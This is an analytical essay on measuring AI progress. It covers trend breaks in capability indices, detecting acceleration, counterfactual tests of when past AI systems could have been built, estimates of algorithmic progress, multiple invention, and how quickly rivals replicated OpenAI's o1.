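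AI is an unlikely cause of this break because it could do so little research at the time. In April 2024, the best models on METR's list had time horizons of under ten minutes. If AI had been speeding up research in general, ordinary models should have benefited as much as reasoning models. But when developers introduced reasoning, they also put more compute into answering each question, expanded RL and trained models to write out their reasoning within the same few months, and the trend data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

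Reasoning models don't explain everything either, since the first ones came out in September 2024, after the whole 90 per cent range for the ECI break. The fit may start the steeper line too early, because two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden step. Some of the acceleration of April 2024 was also probably the end of a stall, as other companies caught up with OpenAI and then passed it. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score rose by only 0.3 points, during GPT-4's record run at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Over the following year, the best score among ordinary models rose by 11 points. The margins of error for models of that period are wide, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration the stall explains.

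### Detection delays and false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested how soon an acceleration could be detected by simulating histories of AI in which they knew the true rate of progress. In a typical run, 600 models appeared over ten years, and capability began to rise twice as fast at the start of 2027. Each model had noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers then applied their method to the scores alone, fitted a line with two segments to the best models, and flagged an acceleration if the second segment was steep enough compared with the first.

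With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, a doubling in the pace of progress was detected within two to three months. Noise had by far the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Accelerations of four or eight times were hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

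The method's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If 20 of 100 such checks involved a real acceleration and the method caught all 20, it would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so most alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

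Real data are also sparser. The simulation included 60 models a year, while Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 break had about 37. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to the actual record, they also found a break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times. That is just below their threshold of 2, so strictly speaking it did not count as a detection.

### Could the speed-up be temporary?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, offer a rival reading of METR's data. New technologies often follow an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then a rapid rise and finally a plateau. They propose that AI has been riding two such curves, one for base models and a later one for reasoning:

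time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The two abilities multiply, because reasoning is useless without a decent base model and makes a good one much better. If the base model alone could manage 10-minute tasks and reasoning multiplied that length by four, the model could manage 40-minute tasks. As the base model's curve flattens, the reasoning curve takes over, and their product can look like one long exponential. The researchers prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last of them passes its midpoint, though at a declining percentage rate, and then levels off.

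In the fit, the base curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it. On this view, the faster progress since 2024 is real but will fade unless there is another breakthrough.

The evidence for those dates is weak. Ge and colleagues had data on 15 models, the latest from November 2025, so the midpoint of the reasoning curve lies half a year beyond their data. They also tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to, which Epoch AI's test avoids. Their two-curve model had a smaller error than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters, and they measured the error in minutes, so a modest percentage error on a recent model counts for more than a huge one on GPT-2. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous and present their model as a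 plausible alternative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* raises the more basic objection that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the predicted plateau enormously.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a simpler version, a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, which has already failed. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. The best models at that time managed tasks of roughly two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four days before the date on their paper, managed twelve-hour tasks.

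*METR time horizons now 10x year* also predicts that the speed-up will fade, with progress slowing in 2026 or 2027, because developers could increase RL very quickly only while it used a small share of their compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow little faster than their total compute.

METR's measure is poorly suited to telling a lasting change of pace from noise, because it becomes unreliable above 16 hours. Only 31 tasks in its enlarged set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

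The ECI can still measure further gains. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for ordinary models. Ho and colleagues had found that linear growth in capability corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizon, so this result favours METR's reading over a plateau. It also suggests that the pace rose once and then held steady, at least until summer 2026.

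In the months since then, noise could easily have misled either side. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and by the end of August no model had beaten it, while the trend line had climbed to 165. This could have looked like the plateau that the S-curves predicted. Then Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The trend for mid-November was 168, so the model was about five months ahead. But its score was still just inside Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the next record, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. A plateau in mid-2026 now looks unlikely, but one high score cannot establish a second acceleration. Epoch AI has also moved the index to a new statistical model (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so old and new scores may not be exactly comparable.

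Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough arrived, but that would make their theory very hard to refute, since any continued growth could count as a new S-curve. To test it, someone would have to name the new technique and show that models without it had levelled off.

### Counting discoveries instead of test scores

If AI has become much better at research, the world's rate of discovery should eventually rise. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* gathers public records from security, mathematics and optimisation, most of which run to summer 2026. METR marked January 2026 on its charts as a date when AI's effects might become visible. Unlike Epoch AI, it did not estimate the date from the data or run a formal test, and it calls its conclusions very loose observations.

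Security shows the clearest change. The table gives METR's counts of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Counted up to | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 1.3% |

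These increases are far too large to be noise, but they don't all have the same explanation. People credited AI with finding many of the new flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, both widely used internet software, but hardly any of Microsoft's. Some people who find flaws may not say they used AI, and fear of AI-assisted attacks may have led companies to spend more on ordinary searches. A higher count also doesn't mean an equal rise in danger. The security company Vulncheck found that disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10 per cent. That gap may narrow, because exploitation often comes months after disclosure.

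In mathematics, METR considers an acceleration likely but hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers need not mean more important results. Lists of famous open problems avoid that difficulty but contain too few solutions to estimate a change in rate. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since 2000. The larger list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a rise in solutions in 2026, many of them credited to AI, but also an unexplained rise in 2024. METR also had to guess the dates of these solutions from the papers cited. Most of these counts predate the AI proofs of autumn 2026.

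Progress in optimisation has not clearly accelerated. METR looked at seven long-running records, including the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware, and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI contributed five improvements to that contest, a fairly small share of the total progress. METR finds this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

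Secrecy could be part of the explanation. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, whereas someone who finds a flaw in cURL normally reports it so the maintainers can fix it. METR's count covers only public discoveries, so it could miss an acceleration in the research that improves AI. But the public contests may also be flat because AI is worse at this work, or because people have spent less on it than on finding security flaws. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

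### The cause of a change in slope

Even a perfectly measured change of slope doesn't identify its cause. A company could double its pace by hiring more researchers, finding a better way to train models or giving its staff AI tools that double their output, and the charts could be identical. Investigators could narrow down the cause of the 2024 break because reasoning models and ordinary models came out at the same time and scored differently. Many of the people who reported flaws in cURL credited AI. The faster progress at Anthropic since late 2025 and in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 is harder to explain because compute, methods and AI assistance all improved together, and more data points on the same chart would not separate their effects.

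## Could the system have been built earlier with today's knowledge?

An investigator can separate the effect of better methods from the effect of better machines by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The earlier-date test combines today's knowledge with the machines, data and budgets of an earlier year. For example, could people in 2005 have built GPT-2, the language model OpenAI trained in 2019, if they had known what AI researchers know now? The reverse test combines the old knowledge with today's resources. Could people who knew only what researchers knew in 2005 have built GPT-2 with today's chips and internet?

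| Today's knowledge, old resources | Old knowledge, today's resources | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Knowledge |
| Fails | Works | Resources |
| Fails | Fails | Both |
| Works | Works | Either would have been enough, or nobody tried |

If a system works both with today's knowledge on old machines and with old knowledge on today's machines, we still need to check whether the old knowledge would have been enough on the old machines. If so, people had everything they needed and nobody tried. If not, either better knowledge or better machines would have closed the gap, as in chess. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with fairly simple methods and 480 special-purpose chess chips. With modern methods, a good home computer of that year would have been about as strong as Kasparov.

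### How many years earlier?

Suppose a system took C operations to train with the methods its builders used, and would take C/A with today's methods. If affordable compute doubles every d years, it was smaller by a factor of A about log₂(A) doublings earlier. Therefore:

years earlier = d × log₂(A)

With A = 1,000 and d = 2 years, log₂(A) is about 10, so the system was feasible about 20 years earlier. Doubling A adds only two years to that estimate, while doubling d adds 20.

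*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves A = 100 for everything else. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which means it doubles every d = 1.7 years. A factor of 100 is log₂(100) = 6.6 doublings, so someone with today's methods and data could have trained GPT-2 for $43,000 about 11 years earlier, in 2008.

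That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Byrnes used a hardware growth rate of 30 per cent a year, which makes d 2.6 years and the date earlier, at 2001. He also guesses that a factor of 8 comes from better training text. A strict test allows only data available at the time, so if nobody could have assembled that text then, A falls to 12.5 and the date becomes later, at 2013.

"Affordable" is ambiguous too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, mostly because developers spent more. If "affordable" means what developers were spending, d is half a year, and a hundredfold gain in methods is equivalent to little more than three years of growth in compute.

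A government could have afforded the computing power to train GPT-2 well before 2019. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight estimates that the training took roughly 10²¹ operations, although estimates range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹. By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Even with 2019 methods, it would have trained GPT-2 in 41 days at full speed, or in about five and a half months at a more realistic quarter of full speed. One of Dynomight's readers doubted that the training data existed then. OpenAI used 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit started only in 2005.

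Dynomight's explanation is that nobody built a large language model earlier because researchers didn't know how to improve language models, what it would cost or how good the result would be. By contrast, when the United States decided in 1961 to land on the Moon, its engineers understood the physics and could plan how to do it. Part of today's knowledge is that large language models work. Dynomight imagines survivors of a collapse who have rebuilt the technology of 2005 and remember only that 10²¹ operations and a lot of text produce a useful model. He thinks they would probably build one sooner than we did, even though they would have to rediscover all the methods.

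Current models could not have been built nearly as early, even with today's knowledge. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of the computation used to train Anthropic's model, which it puts at about 10²⁶ operations, without considering methods or data. The estimate is $105 million on today's chips. On ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, it is $9 billion trillion, about 70 million times the world's current annual output. On Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, it is $12 billion, which a government or a very large company could have paid.

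The $12 billion figure for 2012 understates the difficulty because it covers only the share of each machine's seven-year life that the training would use up. At the speed MIT FutureTech assumes, one Titan would have needed about 470 years to complete the training. To finish in 100 days, a government would have had to buy about 1,700 Titans for more than $160 billion, though it could have used them for other work afterwards.

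The estimated cost also depends on which old machine is chosen. MIT FutureTech's cost for 2012 is 114 times today's. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* describes an Epoch AI simulation in which training on the scale of GPT-4 would have cost only about ten times as much with a gaming card that researchers used in 2012.

### Rebuilding old systems

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained the original, which had fewer than 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), on 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. The original images are lost, so Karpathy made a substitute set from a later collection. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 82 digits. He then tried later methods and a larger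 set of images, first separately and then together, without enlarging the network.

| Digits misread, out of 2,007 | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Whether knowledge or resources were missing depends on the target. Either better methods or more data would have been enough to get below 60 errors. Getting below 40 was possible with better methods but not with more data alone, so knowledge was missing. Getting below 30 took both better methods and more data. Training the network with modern methods would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation, which is slow but practical. Karpathy expected any large further gain to need a bigger network, and therefore a faster computer.

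Hippke (2020) estimated in *Measuring hardware overhang* that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. He simulated old processors by limiting how many positions the program could examine. A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he used Stockfish's own speed on old PCs instead of general measures of processor speed, and revised the date to 1997. PC programs actually reached that level only around 2006, so the hardware overhang in chess was about ten years.

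Better methods helped less on very slow machines. Halving the number of positions Stockfish 8 examined per move lowered its rating by 14 points when it started from 17 million positions, but by 335 points when it started from 8,500.

Hippke also ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, but good home processors had become only 8 times faster. Running the old program on the new hardware closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap in strength, depending on which ratings he used. Neither the faster hardware nor the better program accounts for all the progress, although he tested only fast games.

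### Running a model and training it

A chess program like Stockfish 8 is ready to play once programmers have written it. A neural network must also be trained, which takes far more computing than running the finished model. TechSpot reported that in December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran language models on a Pentium II computer with Windows 98 and 128 megabytes of memory. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* reports speeds of 39 tokens a second for a model with 260,000 parameters and about one token a second for a model with 15 million. The company estimated that a model with a billion parameters, still small by current standards, would need almost two minutes for each token.

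EXO Labs had copied finished models onto the machine. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running a model, and a common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter. At the speeds EXO Labs measured, the smallest model would take about five days to train and the 15-million-parameter model about 28 years. Better code could shorten those times, but nobody could have had the training data in the 1990s, because the small models learned from simple stories written by OpenAI's language models.

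In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll trained a tiny Transformer with 1,216 parameters on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The model learned to reverse a row of eight digits in five and a half minutes, using 32 kilobytes of memory. An early version would have taken an estimated six and a half hours. dbrll sped it up by tuning the learning rates by hand and replacing slow calculations with lookup tables.

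1970s hardware could therefore have supported the basic design of the Transformer, but the useful versions needed machines that did not yet exist. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) points out that reversing digits is a trivial job for an ordinary program, so a researcher of the time would have had little reason to think that the same design could one day write essays.

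### How much have methods improved?

A is the hardest number in the formula to find. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it by fitting a statistical model to published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the period, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues cite and then question. With that gain and d = 1.7, the formula would place the language models of 2012 about 25 years earlier, in the late 1980s.

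That calculation assumes that new methods help small models as much as large ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered the alternative, but in their fits the effect was so small that they left it out. The difference is easiest to see if capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = b + k × ln(compute)

A method that raises b lifts the whole line, so A is the same at every size. But Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 work on a common scale for benchmarks, acknowledge that progress may instead raise k, which makes the line steeper. In that case A depends on C, the compute that the old method would have needed:

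A = (C/C₀)^(1 − k_old/k_new)

C₀ is the amount of compute at which both methods perform equally well. If k rises by a quarter, the exponent is 0.2. The new method then cuts compute tenfold for a system that needed 100,000 times C₀, and a hundredfold for one that needed ten billion times C₀. An investigator who applies the gain from the largest current models to a small old system will therefore estimate much too early a date for when it could have been built.

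To look for this effect, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extending the two trends, they estimated a gap of 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and a few hundred times at those of 2023.

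They found that a second scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Developers had followed the Kaplan scaling rule, which gave too little to text, until a better rule, Chinchilla scaling, replaced it in 2022. The two rules work about equally well for small models, but Chinchilla's advantage grows with model size.

Adding other improvements, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² operations and perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶. In the formula, these gains correspond to 20 years and about seven years. Someone who took today's methods back to the small machines of 2012 would therefore have gained far less than the headline figure of 22,000-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with an earlier version of the figures. Holding compute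 at 10¹⁸ operations reduced the gain from 21,400-fold to 155-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. In that case, people at an earlier date would gain nothing from knowledge beyond what their computers could use.

Scale dependence can also make methods appear to improve when nobody has changed them. Suppose developers keep using the same mixture-of-experts Transformer but train it with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of two. Part of the steady "algorithmic progress" in historical data may therefore come from larger compute budgets that increased the benefit of an existing method.

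The extrapolation is the weak point. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to a 2023 compute budget over a hundred thousand times larger. Across that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

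### Why estimates differ so much

Estimates from 2026 range even more widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 study, collects figures from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He accepts that his earlier study may have been far off, because it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time.

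MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the least compute any model had used to reach a given benchmark score. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models themselves and found a gain of 1.57× a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a similar rate for methods alone. The last column of the table uses d = 1.7 to convert each rate into years of cheaper hardware.

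| Source | Gain per year | What it covers | One year of better methods equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Methods and data, in small models | 1.1 years |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | Methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.2 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.4 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | All training, including RL | 5.7 years |
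| MIRI | 60× | Cheapest model to reach a score | 10 years |

The highest figures are the least suitable for the earlier-date test because they measure how little compute a later developer needs to catch up. One way to catch up is to train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of BERT, a Google language model, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Its developers could do this only because Google had already trained BERT, so the method would not have worked at a date when nobody could afford to train the large model.

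The lowest figures are likely too low. They come from small models, which don't show gains that appear only at scale, and they leave out RL, which has contributed much of the recent progress.

The date this test gives can also depend a lot on whether "today's knowledge" means what anyone can read in published papers or what the best company knows privately. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that advances shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it studied, but that the compute different developers needed for the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61. A factor of 61 corresponds to ten years in the formula.

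### Splitting the gain by idea

If better methods alone would have made the system possible earlier, the missing input was knowledge. People may have lacked one insight or thousands of small ones. The advance could be discontinuous in origin if a single idea made the difference, while a need for thousands would support Hanson's view that tools improve through many small contributions.

An ablation study can help decide between them. Researchers remove one component from a system, or add one to an older system, and measure the change. In Karpathy's rebuild, for example, changing how the network measured its errors raised the number of misread digits from 82 to 87, and a better training procedure then cut it to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, so that the network saw more variety, cut it to 43. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training,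 and a simpler activation function cut it to 32. More than half of the improvement came from shifting the images.

Gundlach and colleagues did the same for language models on a larger scale. Most of the changes they tested, such as new ways to represent word order, each gave less than a twofold gain. At the scale of 2023, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together accounted for 88 per cent of the gain, measured in doublings. On this evidence, progress in pretraining methods looks like two large steps and many small refinements. That progress is more concentrated than Hanson describes, though the Transformer counts as one change only because Gundlach and colleagues didn't test its parts separately.

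Patel and Han found a different distribution when they included data. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each stage between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Using newer text with the same recipe improved compute efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for newer recipes with the same text.

Better training text counts partly as knowledge and partly as a resource. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, so much of the gain came from learning how to choose, which is slow, detailed work of the kind Hanson described. Patel and Han caution that careful selection may matter less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm. Their tests were also fairly easy. They credit newer recipes with making very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models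 cannot measure.

Gains from separate ideas usually overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44, but when they changed recipe and text together, the gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 7.9-fold from a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7.

When ideas overlap, the credit for each one also depends on the order of the tests. Suppose two changes fix the same fault, and either one alone doubles efficiency. Whichever a researcher adds first gets all the credit. If the researcher starts with both and removes either one, neither seems to matter. An ablation study should therefore test combinations as well as single changes.

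Some gains involve no insight. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, one update to a standard software package cut training time by 9 per cent, according to Byrnes.

### Knowledge that came from modern machines

The earlier-date test assumes today's knowledge, but researchers learned much of it from experiments on machines that people did not have then. A hundred of Karpathy's 90-second training runs would take two and a half hours on his laptop, but would have taken 300 days on the 1989 workstation. Stockfish's developers judge a change by playing thousands of quick games. A programmer in 1994 could have run the finished program, but could hardly have run all the tests that made it so strong.

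Methods that help only at scale are especially hard to discover on small machines. At 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer had only about a sixfold advantage over the LSTM, and a clumsy first attempt might have shown no advantage. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at current scales, so researchers could hardly miss it. The Kaplan rule was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models. Byrnes suggests that the error lasted until 2022 because it did little harm before models became very large, and because finding it took many expensive training runs.

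MIT FutureTech argues that both methods and data depend on compute. With more powerful computers, researchers would have learned earlier which ideas worked, and those ideas would have attracted people and money. In 1990 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr were already complaining that slow computers kept neural networks small. Large collections of text also depend on cheap computers, since millions of people had to go online and write the text.

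This argument is persuasive for language models, but it doesn't apply to every missing idea. Karpathy cut errors by 40 per cent by shifting the digit images a pixel. That training run would have taken about eight days on the 1989 workstation, so LeCun's team could have found the trick with the machine they had.

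## Would someone else have made the same advance soon after?

People can miss an idea within their reach for years, as LeCun's team did with the shifted digit images. To account for this, an investigator can apply the test of replaceability, which means estimating how much later someone else would have made the advance without the discoverer. A delay of months suggests that the discoverer drew on shared knowledge that was ready for the advance, while a delay of decades suggests that the advance needed something few people had.

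An advance can be inevitable in the long run and still depend on one person for decades. The English scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810, and others made them again without knowing of his work. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains how the sociologist Robert Merton used the case in 1961 to argue that individual genius cannot account for scientific discovery. But Cavendish had found the rule now called Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm didn't publish it until 1827, 46 years later.

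### Inventions with several inventors

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. It concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. In the best-known case, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the US patent office on 14 February 1876, a few hours apart. Merton collected 261 examples and proposed that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", which several people make or would have made. On this view, the cases that need explaining are "singletons", which only one person makes.

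In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) applied the argument to patent law and gave reasons why inventors converge. A new demand draws many people to the same problem, and a cheaper component makes the same products feasible for everyone at once. Where invention goes step by step, everyone who has reached one step is looking for the next. These conditions all hold in AI, where developers read the same papers, buy similar chips and compete on the same benchmarks.

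Howells and Katznelson (2011), in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"*, examined several of Lemley's cases and found that none was nearly simultaneous. For example, Lemley described the Wright brothers as racing Glenn Curtiss to powered flight, but the Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903, and Curtiss first approached the field in May 1906, when he tried to sell them engines. *Lemley Responds* answers that inventors both build on one another's work and race one another. This supports Lemley's view that invention is cumulative, but it weakens the case that inventors are replaceable, because a rival who builds on an invention is no evidence that it would have existed without its inventor.

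Much of this disagreement is about how precisely to describe an invention. Many people made electric lamps with glowing filaments, but the lamp patented by Edison's rivals Sawyer and Man lasted only a few hours, and Edison's lasted about a hundred times as long. A looser description fits more inventors and makes the delay between them seem shorter.

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, reduced this problem by grading the matches. He took about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found a match of some kind for 105 of them, or 55 per cent. Only 72, or 38 per cent, had more than one success or near-success. He tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which he developed after examining a sample of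 Charles Goodyear's rubber. But Potter often couldn't tell whether two inventors had worked independently.

### What the coincidences prove

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of simultaneous discoveries shows that they are possible, but not how common they are. Surveys of whole fields give much lower figures than the lists suggest. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, two or more teams had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. At the US patent office, disputes between people claiming the same invention affected about 0.02 per cent of patents granted.

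These rates imply how long a discovery might be delayed. If somebody else has a chance h of making a discovery each year, the chance that nobody has made it after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. Clancy calculates that at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else has discovered an abandoned idea after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it falls to 12 per cent.

Important problems are probably closer to the second figure, because more people work on them. The most popular group of proteins in the same database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy concludes that the loss of any one person threatens minor branches of science, but that the main lines of research are fairly safe. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards.

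Rediscovery rates are hard to observe because once a result is published, the people best able to find it independently read it instead. The Cold War partly removed this obstacle by separating Soviet and American mathematicians. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on a type of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Without the exchange of papers, American mathematicians had left the area largely unexplored, even though they were a large and able community.

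Chance alone can also produce a long list of multiples. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery, and on average one of them succeeds. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k discoverers is e⁻¹/k!. There is a 37 per cent chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37 per cent chance that one person does and a 26 per cent chance that several do. Of the discoveries that people make, 42 per cent would be multiples. The other 58 per cent would not have been made without their single discoverer.

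The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, that this distribution predicts nearly all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He later tested explanations for 579 multiples and found that chance did better than either the spirit of the times or individual genius. He estimates that over a third of potential discoveries are never made. Those discoveries can't be counted, so the estimate depends on how good the model is. Still, it shows that a long list of multiples doesn't prove that discovery is inevitable.

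Merton (1963) qualified his own claim of inevitability in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has properly identified because historians count the people who solved a problem and not those who tried and failed. He also thought that a scientific genius does what would otherwise take a considerable number of lesser scientists. On that view, a genius is replaceable only if enough other people are working on the problem.

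### From o1 to R1

Investigators can't isolate AI developers from one another, so they instead measure replication lag, the time between one developer's release and another's release of a comparable system. Reasoning models are a well-documented case, because OpenAI announced the first prominent one without explaining how to build it.

| Date | Release | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath, from the Chinese company DeepSeek | A new RL method, in full |
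| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | The model and its scores, but not the training method, the data or the model's full reasoning |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | A working model with visible reasoning, but no paper |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | A working model, but no method |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | The model's parameters and a detailed paper, but not the training data |
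| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | A detailed paper, but not the parameters |

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full version of o1. On a 2024 American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and o1 scored 79.2. If rivals had been working independently, a 50 per cent chance of a match within six months would imply an h of 75 per cent a year, far above anything in Clancy's survey. This suggests that either many capable teams were already close to the same advance, or o1 helped rivals reach it.

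DeepSeek's paper contains good evidence that the company did much of the work itself. Its researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, a computer checked them, and training made the better-than-average answers more likely. Its score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The researchers also describe trying and abandoning two more elaborate techniques that many outsiders had suspected were behind o1. A team that already knew OpenAI's method would have had little reason to try them. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

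DeepSeekMath introduced the RL method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so o1 can't have inspired it. But at that point the method had raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems only from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent, so DeepSeek had the main technique but no sign yet of how much it could improve a model.

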